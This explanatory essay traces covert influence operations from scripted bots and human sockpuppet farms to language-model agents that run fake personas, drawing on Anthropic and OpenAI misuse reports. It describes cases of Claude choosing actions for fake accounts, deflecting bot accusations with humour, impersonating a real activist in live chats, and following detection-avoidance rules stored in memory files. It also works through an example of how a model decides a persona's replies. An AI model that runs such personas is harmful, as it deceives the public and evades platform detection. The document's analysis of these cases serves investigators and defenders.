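# From scripted bots to language-model agents that run fake personas in influence operations

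## What a persona network is and what it takes to run one

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. This secrecy separates it from ordinary campaigning or advertising, and Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, counts only efforts to sway public debate and decisions "that rely in part or in whole on covert activity". In May 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, Russia, whose staff posed as other people online, covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas. One side protested against an Islamic centre, and the other against the protest.

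Operators work through personas, also called sockpuppets. A persona is the invented or stolen identity behind an account, with a name, a biography, a voice and a history. Russian military intelligence used the persona Alice Donovan to send articles to news websites. After outsiders exposed the persona, the agency wrote to at least one outlet, falsely claiming that "she" had deleted her own Facebook account. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) uses this case, among others, to show how operators "backstop" a false identity by maintaining the same fake person on several sites, so that each profile makes the others more believable.

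A persona network is a set of personas that an operator runs for one purpose and tries to make look unconnected. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example. Someone creates a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country, and over one week all of them promote the same political view. A reader who comes across a dozen of these accounts sees what looks like independent agreement.

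A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes new text in response to instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. By itself, a model only produces text. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator in Kenya had Claude turn his talking points into batches of fifty posts meant to sound like spontaneous comments, but he had to get them onto social media by other means.

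An agent is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions. With access to an account, it can read the feed, pick a post to answer, write and publish the reply, and store a note of what it did for next time. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), each simulated agent has a persona, a memory of past interactions, and an action policy that selects between posting, commenting, re-sharing and following. A network of many personas also needs an orchestrator, which can be a person or another model, to decide which persona does what and when.

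Most people use models that run on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect requests and close accounts. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, where the developer can't see the requests. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B to simulate whole influence campaigns.

### The jobs

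Nimmo and Hutchins break an online operation into ten phases, from acquiring accounts and disguising them to surviving a takedown. They wrote for investigators, who can disrupt an operation by stopping any one phase, so they included only behaviour that an outsider can observe and left out the operator's strategic goal. Olejnik and colleagues also use ten phases but describe the campaign from the inside, starting with reconnaissance and narrative design and ending with adaptation and evaluation. Together, the two schemes yield eight jobs that a person or a program has to do to keep a persona network running.

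| Job | What the work is | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims | Settling whose beliefs or conduct to change, and in which direction | A French advertising agency's network took whichever political side a client paid for | Anthropic |
| Finding targets | Learning which people or groups to approach | The Internet Research Agency tracked the size of American online groups and how many comments their posts drew | Nimmo and Hutchins |
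| Creating accounts | Opening or buying accounts and giving each a believable owner | In 2020 the same agency invented editors for a website called PeaceData, with computer-generated portraits and matching profiles on several networks | Nimmo and Hutchins |
| Writing | Producing posts, replies and articles | PeaceData recruited real freelance writers who did not know whom they were working for | Nimmo and Hutchins |
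| Deciding when and where to engage | Picking the conversation to enter and the person to answer | An Iranian operation in 2021 put independence-themed hashtags on its posts about Scotland | Nimmo and Hutchins |
| Coordinating accounts | Dividing the work among personas while keeping them apart | A Mexican operator in 2018 directed automated Twitter activity from a spreadsheet | Nimmo and Hutchins |
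| Measuring results | Finding out what drew a response | The Internet Research Agency followed posts per day, likes and retweets | Nimmo |
| Reviewing | Checking actions before or after they happen, with power to change or stop them | Correctors, managers and a committee vetted material for a network linked to an Iranian opposition group | Anthropic |

Few operations do all eight jobs well. The Chinese network Spamouflage wrote and posted in bulk for years but often made no attempt to reach an audience, not even by adding a hashtag. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "post and pray". An operation can also give several jobs to one person or divide one job among many people.

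From here on, it matters whether a person, a fixed rule, or a model does each job. The word "automated" blurs this because it covers both automation and discretion. Automation is the degree to which a process runs without a person present. Discretion is the range of choices made by the model rather than by a person or a fixed rule. A timer that publishes the same slogan every hour is fully automated and has no discretion. If a model selects whom to answer and what to tell them, but a clerk pastes in each reply by hand, the model has a good deal of discretion and the process has very little automation.

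The central question is whether a language model that takes over these jobs gains operational control of the network. It has operational control if it decides what the personas do from day to day and nobody else can notice and correct its decisions in time. If it does gain control, the next question is whether the network is also a channel that reaches many people.

### The Breakout Scale

To answer the second half of that question, investigators need a measure of reach, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale. Nimmo devised it while he was head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media. He doubted that outsiders could measure an operation's effect on opinion while it was under way. They rarely know what the operator wanted, they usually start watching partway through, and many other things affect opinion on a subject like a war or an election. Raw traffic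 figures are a poor substitute. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content, but that figure leaves out every other platform and doesn't show how often anyone saw the content.

The scale is therefore based on what investigators can observe. Nimmo calls the place where an operator plants a message the insertion point. A breakout happens when the message spreads organically into a new community. The six categories record how far the message has spread at a given moment, so an operation can move down the scale as well as up.

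A Category One operation stays on one platform and inside the community where it began. Nimmo's example is a 2017 Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, then fell to zero activity within a couple of hours.

An operation is in Category Two if its message breaks out but stays on one platform, or if the operator posts it on several platforms and it breaks out on none. Spamouflage was the second kind in 2019. It had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts.

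In Category Three, a story breaks out on several platforms, but the mainstream press has not yet covered it. Operations seldom stay in this category for long, since a story that spreads this well tends to attract reporters. Nimmo places the "Pizzagate" and QAnon conspiracy theories here for the period before newspapers wrote about them.

Material reaches Category Four when traditional media carry it. In January 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in an article as examples of American opinion. Hostile coverage also counts because it brings the material to new readers.

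Category Five requires a celebrity or a politician to amplify the message. The musician Roger Waters did so when he repeated a false claim, spread by the Russian and Syrian governments, that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, were fake.

Category Six covers operations that trigger a policy response or some other concrete action, or that call for violence. Russian military intelligence reached it in 2016, when its leak of stolen Democratic Party emails led the party's chairwoman to resign.

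The Houston rallies also rank as Category Six, because the agency advised demonstrators to bring firearms. Yet fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim protest and about sixty to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. An operation can therefore rank high because it is urgent or has spread far, and still have a negligible effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues more generally that platform metrics are at best intermediate variables, and that the test of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation.

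The scale also misses some effects at its lower end. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds it appropriate for operations that seek virality but limited for others. In one of Anthropic's Category Two cases, an agent impersonated a real Iranian activist in live conversations with his contacts. Counting platforms or communities doesn't measure how those conversations affected the people in them.

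Investigators also apply the categories loosely. Anthropic put an operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but said it had found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's definitions, an operation on many platforms with no breakout belongs in Category Two. The evidence behind a rating is therefore a safer guide than the number.

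### What each kind of source can see

Some of the evidence comes from leaked brochures and internal documents, and the companies selling these systems have every reason to exaggerate. An Istanbul technology company described its platform for Malaysian politics as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", and its dashboards showed engagement in the millions. Anthropic could not verify those figures, which came from the company's own tools, and found no evidence that the activity had spread into authentic communities. Brochures can still be partly accurate. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, and three years later Anthropic found an account building capabilities that closely matched it. Anthropic could not confirm the later stages in the brochure, such as infiltrating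 private groups and compromising devices. Such documents are useful as evidence of what a firm offered, but establishing what it delivered requires another source.

Model developers are well placed to see preparation because operators plan campaigns, choose targets and draft material in conversations with a model, sometimes before they post anything. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports. These conversations are the most direct evidence of who decides what.

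Anthropic says, however, that its visibility ends once an operation is live, and that it then depends on open-source research, industry data and public reporting. A developer may also miss some of the preparation because operators use more than one model, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found with a Chinese influence operator. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI tied ChatGPT accounts in Russia to posts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel, but could not establish how the operators were related to the people who seemed to represent the think tank. If an operator runs an open-weight model on private machines, the developer sees nothing. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it found and says they are not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common a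 practice is.

Social media platforms see accounts, the internet addresses behind them, the timing of posts and the reactions of real users, so they are the better source on reach, but they do not see prompts. If seventy accounts publish near-identical links within minutes, a platform can infer that they are coordinated, but it cannot tell from that pattern whether a script, a model or a person with a spreadsheet is behind them. Independent researchers see even less of what lies behind an account, though Nimmo and Hutchins note that they are often better at following an operation from one platform to the next. Olejnik and colleagues expect agents to make campaigns harder to detect, because each post and each account may look ordinary and only the pattern across many of them reveals the campaign.

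Press reports can reveal information that companies and researchers do not publish, such as a government's assessment of who ordered an operation. But they may rely on unnamed officials, so readers cannot tell whether those officials saw the evidence or only heard about it, or what their government stood to gain from the story. Such claims are more credible once a company or researcher has independently confirmed part of them.

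Operators sometimes lie about their own success. After about a hundred of its Instagram accounts were taken down shortly before the 2018 American elections, the Internet Research Agency announced that it had many more and had already decided the result. The claim was false, and people ridiculed it. Nimmo and Hutchins call it "perception hacking" when an operator tries to gain influence by persuading people that it already has it.

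## Scripted bots and software for managing personas by hand

A scripted bot is an account whose posts and timing follow fixed rules. Its script has up to three parts. A template supplies the words, usually with a few gaps that the program fills from lists. A schedule sets when the account posts. A trigger is a condition, such as a keyword in someone else's post, that sets off a particular action. The script's writer makes all the choices in advance.

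### Why copies are easy to find

Suppose an operator wants a town to turn against a bridge toll and writes this template:

> As a {nurse / driver / pensioner} from {one of ten districts}, I am {sick of / angry about} the new bridge toll. {Scrap it now! / Time to scrap it!}

The program can make 3 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 120 different posts from this template. If two hundred accounts post once each, at least eighty of them will repeat an earlier post word for word. The rest differ only in the words that fill the gaps, and anyone who searches for the fixed words in order will find the whole set. Longer lists produce more variants but don't change the fixed words.

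Shared schedules also leave a trace, because accounts on the same timer tend to post together. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains that detection methods generally look for activity so similar across accounts that independent people are unlikely to have produced it. Investigators can use this similarity to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove on its own that the accounts are fake, since real supporters of a cause also paste in its slogans.

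Scripted bots also fail in conversation. Suppose they complain about a bridge toll whenever a post contains the word "toll". When a newspaper reports the death toll from a factory fire, a bot posing as a pensioner replies with a complaint about the bridge. If a neighbour asks one of the accounts which bridge it takes to work, the script has no answer unless its author foresaw the question, and an answer from a stock list will probably fail at the next question. The author can keep adding rules, but each new rule covers only a remark that somebody anticipated.

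These bots were still useful for tasks that required no conversation. Olejnik and colleagues write that they could amplify messages, repeat slogans and create artificial engagement, but were repetitive and brittle. An operator who wanted a persona to answer questions convincingly had to pay a person to run it.

### The Internet Research Agency's shifts

In August 2013 an advertisement on Russian social networks offered "internet operators" in St Petersburg 1,180 roubles a shift, plus free food, to post comments and write blogs. Applicants could choose among three eight-hour shifts and would report their work with screenshots. Hettena's *The Origins of the Internet Research Agency* reproduces the advertisement.

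The journalist Adrian Chen described the work in a 2015 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, which StopFake republished. His main source was Ludmila Savchuk, an activist who spent two and a half months at the agency and leaked what she found. Managers gave her a list of opinions to promote each day and a stream of notes on how to treat the latest news. She worked two twelve-hour days, then had two days off. Over each pair of shifts she had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts.

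That quota works out at one item every seven to nine minutes. Savchuk earned 41,000 roubles a month, then worth $777, so if she met her quota exactly, the agency paid her roughly 50 to 60 cents per item. She ran only three personas, one of them a fortune-teller called Cantadora, whose blog mixed advice on relationships and weight loss with predictions of glory for Vladimir Putin. Much of the other output was cruder. Another former employee, Marat Burkhardt, wrote 135 comments a day on little-read message boards about remote Russian towns.

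The fullest account of the agency's American work is the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, an indictment from February 2018. Its claims are allegations, though many quote internal messages. According to the indictment, the agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty employees worked on its American project. They posted in day and night shifts to match American time zones, and the agency gave them lists of American holidays.

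Managers decided how many accounts to run and which would publish material or only promote it. They also checked the results. In September 2016, a reviewer criticised the employee who ran a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" for publishing too few attacks on Hillary Clinton.

All this labour let the agency talk to people. In June 2016 employees posing as Americans talked to a member of a grassroots organisation in Texas, who advised them to concentrate on "purple states", where either party might win. The phrase then became common in the agency's planning. For rallies in Florida that August, employees used the personas to hire one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to appear as Clinton in a prison uniform, jobs that a keyword script could not have negotiated.

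According to *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), Project Lakhta, the wider programme that included the agency, spent about $12 million in 2016 and slightly more in 2017. Holt, an FBI agent, took the figures from the project's budgets. A price per persona can't be calculated from them, because they also cover rent, advertising and websites, and because much of the work was aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union.

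The larger problem for an operator was that more output required more staff. To hold twice as many conversations, the agency needed about twice as many writers, and more people to train and check them. Chen's witnesses describe classes in grammar and the correct political line. Schroeder and colleagues blame blunt messages, slow revision and reliance on human labour for the limited reach of the agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

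Employees were also a security risk. Savchuk copied dozens of documents and secretly filmed the office. In September 2017 another worker, Irina Kaverzina, emailed a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she was covering tracks.

By 2018 the project was also paying for some automation. Holt lists rented software for managing Twitter posts and gaining followers among the project's expenses for the first half of that year.

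### Software that kept the identities apart

Someone who runs several personas has to remember which one has a sister in Leeds and which one claims to be a nurse. Each persona also needs its own login and has to seem to connect from the right place. Persona management software handles these tasks, though with early versions a person still wrote the messages.

The United States military bought such a system for Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Washington Times (2011) identified the seller as Ntrepid, a San Diego company. According to a *Guardian* report carried by Common Dreams (2011), the contract allowed up to fifty operators to run up to ten identities each, for a maximum of 500, and each identity was to have a convincing background and history. Boing Boing's *US military launches Operation Sock Puppet, pays contractor $2.76m* (2011) gives the price in its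 headline, which comes to about $5,500 for each of 500 personas, excluding operators' wages.

The software made each persona appear to connect from its supposed home. It also showed the operator the time, weather and local news there, so that a serviceman in Florida wouldn't say good morning when it was midnight for the persona. A Central Command spokesman told The Washington Times that the military used the program for classified work against extremist propaganda abroad, and never on sites owned by American companies. The contract terms show what Central Command ordered, but not how many personas its staff ran or what those personas achieved.

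Twelve years later, reporters posing as clients recorded a group of Israeli contractors who called themselves Team Jorge pitching a much larger system. Andrzejewski (2023) describes the investigation in *Team Jorge*, written for Forbidden Stories. DW identifies the group's leader as Tal Hanan, a former special forces operative, who denies any wrongdoing.

Their product was Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS. The Guardian (2023) reported that it controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. One, "Canaelan", was a blond man from Sheffield who tweeted about basketball, Taylor Swift and the price of a KitKat. According to the *Guardian* passage that Gizmodo quotes, Hanan scrolled through dozens of profiles during the demonstration and showed how to create new ones in an instant.

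Risky Business reports that Hanan's brother Zohar, the company's chief executive, claimed one operator could have "like 300 profiles". That is thirty times the ratio in the Central Command contract, and at that rate a hundred people could run all the company's profiles. But 300 profiles would get only 96 seconds each in an eight-hour day, while Savchuk's quota allowed her at least six minutes per item. If the claim is true, most of the profiles must have been idle at any given time, or the software was posting for them. Zohar Hanan had a commercial reason to exaggerate, however, and he also promised that a whole country would be repeating the client's message within two hours.

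### Meliorator

Meliorator, a program used by affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT, is better documented. American, Dutch and Canadian agencies examined it and published a joint advisory, the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (July 2024). RT had access to Meliorator as early as 2022. As of June 2024, the program worked only on X, although its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

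The operator's control panel had a tab for "souls" and a tab for "thoughts". A soul was a stored identity. The operator picked an archetype or a few traits, and the program filled in the rest, including a location, a political ideology and a biography. Every account then kept one of three roles for life:

- Accounts with full profiles, including a photograph and a short statement of political views, did most of the posting.
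- Accounts with almost nothing on their profiles mainly "liked" what others had shared.
- Accounts built from data collected on the web gathered followers and repeated disinformation from other accounts. These looked the most genuine.

A thought was a stored behaviour. It could make one soul or a group of them like, share or repost something, or comment on another user's post with a video or a link. The Justice Department published examples from autumn 2023. In one, a supposed American voter answers a congressional or presidential candidate's posts about Ukraine with a video of Putin justifying the war. In another, a supposed Minneapolis resident called Ricardo Abbott posts a Putin video about Poland. Neither post required understanding what someone else had written.

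More than a decade after the Central Command contract, talking to strangers was still the hard part of running fake personas. Meliorator could receive and answer direct messages, but the FBI advisory says it generally avoided them to limit the need to respond in real time.

Both governments' accounts and the press called the program "AI-enhanced", a label that could mislead. The advisory says that AI technologies generated the profile photographs, and it names Faker, a freely available tool, as the source of photographs and biographical details. Programmers ordinarily use Faker to fill test databases with invented names and addresses. The advisory also says the program could tailor the topic and framing of messages to a bot's archetype, but it doesn't describe a language model doing this or explain how much of the wording people wrote.

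The Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X, the number most often cited for this case, and seized two internet domains that the operators had used to create email addresses for registering accounts. It did not seize the accounts themselves. X suspended those that remained, having already removed a significant number on its own. So 968 is not the size of the network, and the joint advisory gives no total.

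### The fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, then both at Indiana University, described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use a language model to write their posts. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency websites and replied to and reposted one another. Yang and Menczer called the network fox8, after one of the sites.

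ChatGPT sometimes declined a request and opened its refusal with a phrase such as "as an AI language model". The software behind the accounts tweeted whatever text came back, including the refusals, and Yang and Menczer found the network by searching for them. No person read the posts before they went out, and no program filtered out refusals.

With fluent text, posts no longer needed to share a frame, as they had with the bridge-toll template. The rest of the automation was still simple. The accounts divided their activity among posts, replies and reposts in such similar proportions that Yang and Menczer suspected a single probabilistic rule controlled them all. But their search could only catch careless operators, so fox8 is poor evidence of what more careful ones were doing at the time.

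### Writing, remembering and deciding

These systems differ in which of three functions they gave to software: generating text; storing each persona's name, history and login; and deciding whether to answer a given post, as which persona, and for what purpose.

| System | Text | Identities | Decisions about actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Template | Little to store | Rules that the author fixed in advance |
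| Internet Research Agency | Employees | Employees | Managers and employees |
| Central Command software | Operators | Software | Operators |
| AIMS | Unclear | Software | Unclear, beyond the seller's claims |
| Meliorator | Unclear how much came from people | Software | Operators, through stored behaviours |
| fox8 | Probably ChatGPT | Software | Probably one simple rule |

Meliorator could make a group of accounts repost a video without an operator present, but someone had set up that behaviour in advance, and the program did not check whether the video suited the conversation. Before 2025, the documented cases mostly automated writing and record-keeping, while a person or a fixed rule still chose whom to approach and when to stay silent.

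## Language models that decide what each persona does

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial operator that had Claude decide whether each of more than a hundred fake accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

In agentic persona management, a language model decides what each fake persona does. A program collects a real user's post and gives it to the model along with a record of one persona's biography, opinions, manner of speaking and past activity. The model picks an action from a short list. If it chooses to comment, it also writes the comment in the persona's voice and language. A program or a person then carries out the action and adds it to the record, so the model can take it into account next time.

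When a model only writes text on request, the operator still makes these decisions, including whether to post, on what subject and to what effect. In June 2026 OpenAI described users, probably on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, who wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. ChatGPT had to make the invented Americans sound convincing, but a request for posts doesn't let it choose whom they answer. The Kenyan operator likewise chose the topics and hashtags for his batches of fifty tweets.

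A program can send such requests automatically. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found one that called Claude for batches of fifteen headlines, three invented news stories and fifteen image prompts. A second script queued the finished videos for YouTube well in advance. The process ran with little oversight, but the operator had set the size of the batches, the political side they took and the schedule. Claude generated text in a highly automated process but did not decide what any account did.

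A model can also build the software for a network without making the network's daily decisions. The Istanbul company that sold a platform for Malaysian politics used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts. One dashboard let a user set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive. Anthropic writes that the company used Claude to "engineer and run" the network, but doesn't describe Claude choosing actions for individual accounts.

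The option to ignore a post is the clearest mark of agentic persona management. The fox8 accounts published even ChatGPT's refusals, because their software didn't check whether a post was worth making. Delegating that judgement to a model also saves the operator labour. If a hundred personas each come across fifty posts a day, that makes 5,000 decisions, most of them to do nothing, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need almost fourteen hours.

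### The influence-as-a-service operation of 2025

Anthropic called the business "influence-as-a-service" because it appeared to sell campaigns to clients in several countries. The Hacker News (2025), which quotes the full report by Anthropic researchers Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, reports at least four campaigns. Some personas promoted the United Arab Emirates as a better place to do business than heavily regulated Europe. Others talked about energy security to Europeans or about cultural identity to Iranians. The network also supported Albanian figures, criticised opposition politicians in a European country Anthropic did not name, and backed development projects and politicians in Kenya.

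None of the clients was in the United States. Anthropic found the clients' themes consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that any government was a customer. The clients supplied the aims. The operator kept a separate set of narratives for each client and gave every persona a political alignment to match.

The operator stored the personas as records in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of information. Each record covered the persona's attributes, its history of engagement and the themes it was supposed to promote. These records let Claude keep a persona consistent across X and Facebook. They also let the operator update many personas at once, whereas the Internet Research Agency's managers had to send notes to staff.

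*Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, contrasts AI-run personas with those of 2016 to 2020, which it describes as static accounts with thin backstories. That description fits most scripted bots but not the personas that employees ran by hand, such as Alice Donovan or Cantadora the fortune-teller.

Claude did several of the jobs that such an employee would have done. It helped create the personas and keep them consistent, made the engagement decisions, and wrote replies in the appropriate language. It also did a small part of the reviewing, since it wrote prompts for two image-generation tools and evaluated the pictures they produced.

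Other users sometimes accused the accounts of being bots. The operator had left a standing instruction to respond with humour or sarcasm. Claude had to recognise these accusations, whatever form they took, and write a joke that suited both the persona and the accuser.

Anthropic reported that the network "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts, an average of at least a couple of hundred for each of the hundred personas. The figure describes the network's activity and may include people who received a "like" and never noticed. It doesn't measure how many people answered, followed a persona or changed their minds. No content went viral, and the operator seems not to have wanted that, since the personas held moderate views and stayed in conversations for the long term.

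### One post, followed through the decision

Suppose a client wants to turn a town against the bridge toll from the earlier example. One of the network's personas is Marta, a 52-year-old bus driver with a dry sense of humour. Her record shows that she once mentioned a son who drives across the bridge to work. A real resident, a teacher at the local school, writes that the new charge would at least pay to fix her classroom's leaking roof. A keyword bot would miss the post because it doesn't contain the word "toll".

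The program gives the model the teacher's post, Marta's record and the client's theme. The model then has four options:

- A "like" would make Marta look like a supporter of the charge, which contradicts her record.
- Sharing the post would carry an argument for the charge to her followers.
- A comment would let her object, but it would also draw attention to the post and invite questions.
- Ignoring the post carries no risk, and it leaves the teacher's argument unanswered.

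The model chooses to reply to the teacher. Writing as Marta, it agrees that the roof is a disgrace and complains that her son will suffer for it every morning. The program posts the reply and records that Marta has spoken to this teacher and wants the roof repaired, so the model can keep her story consistent if the subject comes up again in a month.

The program also gives the model the post with the record of Pavel, a retired angler who has so far talked only about fishing and parking. The model has Pavel ignore the post. Marta and Pavel have the same client, but nothing in their words or timing connects them.

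Then the teacher remarks that Marta sounds like a machine. If the operator has instructed the model to answer such remarks with humour, it has to use what it knows about Marta to write a joke that a tired bus driver might make. It also has to judge from the teacher's tone whether the conversation is worth continuing.

The model's freedom is limited in this example. The operator chose the client, wrote or approved Marta's record, and restricted the model to four actions. A person or a program also picked the teacher's post out of the thousands that appeared that day. If a person picks the posts, that person largely decides where to engage, and the model decides only how to respond. Anthropic's summary of the 2025 case doesn't explain how the posts reached Claude.

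Researchers can measure part of what the model does for Marta. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) describes tests in which small language models, running on ordinary hardware, responded to real discussions from online boards. Each model had a persona with demographic details, a tone and a political stance. The main measure, "persona fidelity", is how consistently those traits appear across many outputs. Another small model scored the outputs, with no human judges. A high score therefore means that a second model recognised the traits, which is weaker evidence than message board regulars accepting the persona as one of their own. The measure also covers only the writing, so it can't show whether the model would choose well between having Marta reply and having her stay silent.

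### Memory that lasts from one session to the next

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. The Marta persona still has a son a month later because a program saved that fact in a file and includes the file in the model's input each time. Engineers call this storage persistent memory.

A persona's record holds facts about a single identity. Operators also keep instruction files with standing orders, such as words to avoid or sources to trust, that may apply to a whole network. A doctrine file is an instruction file that sets out a political mission.

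In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that operators were increasingly building their campaigns into persistent files instead of directing a model prompt by prompt. Some reused the same doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. People producing material from the same file didn't need to coordinate or even know one another. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method.

#### "Viktor"

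Anthropic labels each group it catches GTG, for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. GTG-84006 ran an operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media.

The users shared an agent called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. Viktor had several workspaces, each with its own long-term memory files. Over time, the users filled these files with banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" that the others could reuse. These files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session.

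Most of the output replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, with the MEK's variant, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, although the users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordinating. It thinks the users were probably directed centrally, but could not verify to what extent. Shared files could produce much of this uniformity even without daily orders.

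Viktor's most unusual task was to impersonate a living activist. A user had the agent clone the man's Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now him. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize the account was AI-assisted.

An invented persona like Marta starts without friends and has to earn trust, whereas the cloned activist was already trusted. But his contacts also remembered his past, so a wrong detail could have given the agent away. The model got his style and public opinions from the thousands of posts, which couldn't include everything he had told his friends in private.

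The operation also analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, it collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted individuals by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them. Other operations have profiled voters and politicians in similar ways. At least once, the impersonation accounts sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than thirty contacts at the same time. This resembles a scripted broadcast more than a conversation, and Anthropic doesn't report whether a person ordered it.

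The agent could work unattended even though correctors, managers and a committee vetted its output, because Viktor could draft posts overnight for the committee to read in the morning. Approving every line of a live chat would have been harder, because the committee would have had to keep pace with the conversation. It may instead have settled the persona and its political line in advance and left the replies to the agent. Anthropic doesn't report which outputs the committee saw, how quickly it answered or how often it rejected something.

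#### "Deadshot"

GTG-84002 was a single operator who used Claude through a private platform, under the name "Deadshot". Deadshot seems to have been a character that Claude played for the operator, not a persona shown to the public. A master doctrine file in the platform's setup gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions: "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle ..."

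Anthropic linked the operator with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The doctrine file named some of these officials as the intended recipients of the work. The Emirates did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the news agency AFP, whose report NDTV published as *Detected UAE-Linked Campaign To Influence Sudan Conflict Narratives*.

Outside social media, the operator created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports under its name. The operator also used Claude to research prominent journalists and eighteen members of the European Parliament, and to compile dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary force since 2023. Critics accuse the Emirates of backing that force, but the Emirati government denies this.

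Claude drafted testimony for two people to read to the UN Human Rights Council, under a restriction that barred both speeches from mentioning the Emirates. It is unclear whether they read it. In the overview of its September 2026 report, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its case study of GTG-84002 it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

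The operator also funded and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. An internal report called their apparent independence the network's "greatest strategic asset". On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics that blamed the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood for instability in the region. A person could have coordinated those posts with a spreadsheet, without a language model. Anthropic does not describe Claude choosing which of the 300 accounts should answer a post or stay out of a conversation.

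### What a doctrine file leaves open

A sceptic could say that Deadshot decided nothing, because somebody had written down the mission and the model kept following it for hundreds of sessions, much as a timer keeps posting the same slogan.

One way to test this is to give a careful reader the written instructions and an incoming post, and ask what the account will do. For a scripted bot, the reader can always work out the answer, because the bot complains whenever a post contains the word "toll". But two careful readers could study Marta's record and the client's theme and still disagree about whether she should answer the teacher, so the model has to decide. Similarly, nobody could work out the contents of a dossier on a European politician from one sentence about dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood.

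More specific instructions, such as a rule against answering the same person twice in one day, leave the model fewer choices. If the operator orders a comment on every post about a topic and supplies the argument, the model chooses only the words and is again just generating text on request. Longer instructions don't necessarily settle more choices. Fifty pages on a movement's ideology may not help the model decide whether to reply to someone, which a single line forbidding all replies would settle.

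A language model can exercise discretion over what a persona does even if it didn't pick the goal and has no inner experience of choosing. The Internet Research Agency's employees also worked towards aims that others had set, and they still had to improvise their conversations with Americans.

The 2025 operation fits the definition of agentic persona management best, because Anthropic says that Claude chose whether each account acted or stayed silent. Viktor fits it in the live chats, because no prepared file could have covered what the activist's friends would write. It is not known who picked the contacts or who decided when to end a conversation. Deadshot is the weakest fit. Claude had room to choose what went into reports, profiles and speeches, and persistent memory can keep a model on one mission for months, but there is no evidence that Claude directed the fake accounts.

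How much the model's choices mattered also depends on how often people changed them. Anthropic does not report how often this happened with Viktor or Deadshot. For the 2025 operation, the figure is missing from both Anthropic's summary and The Hacker News's account of the full report. Anthropic did write, however, that users were starting to orchestrate bot networks with models "semi-autonomously".

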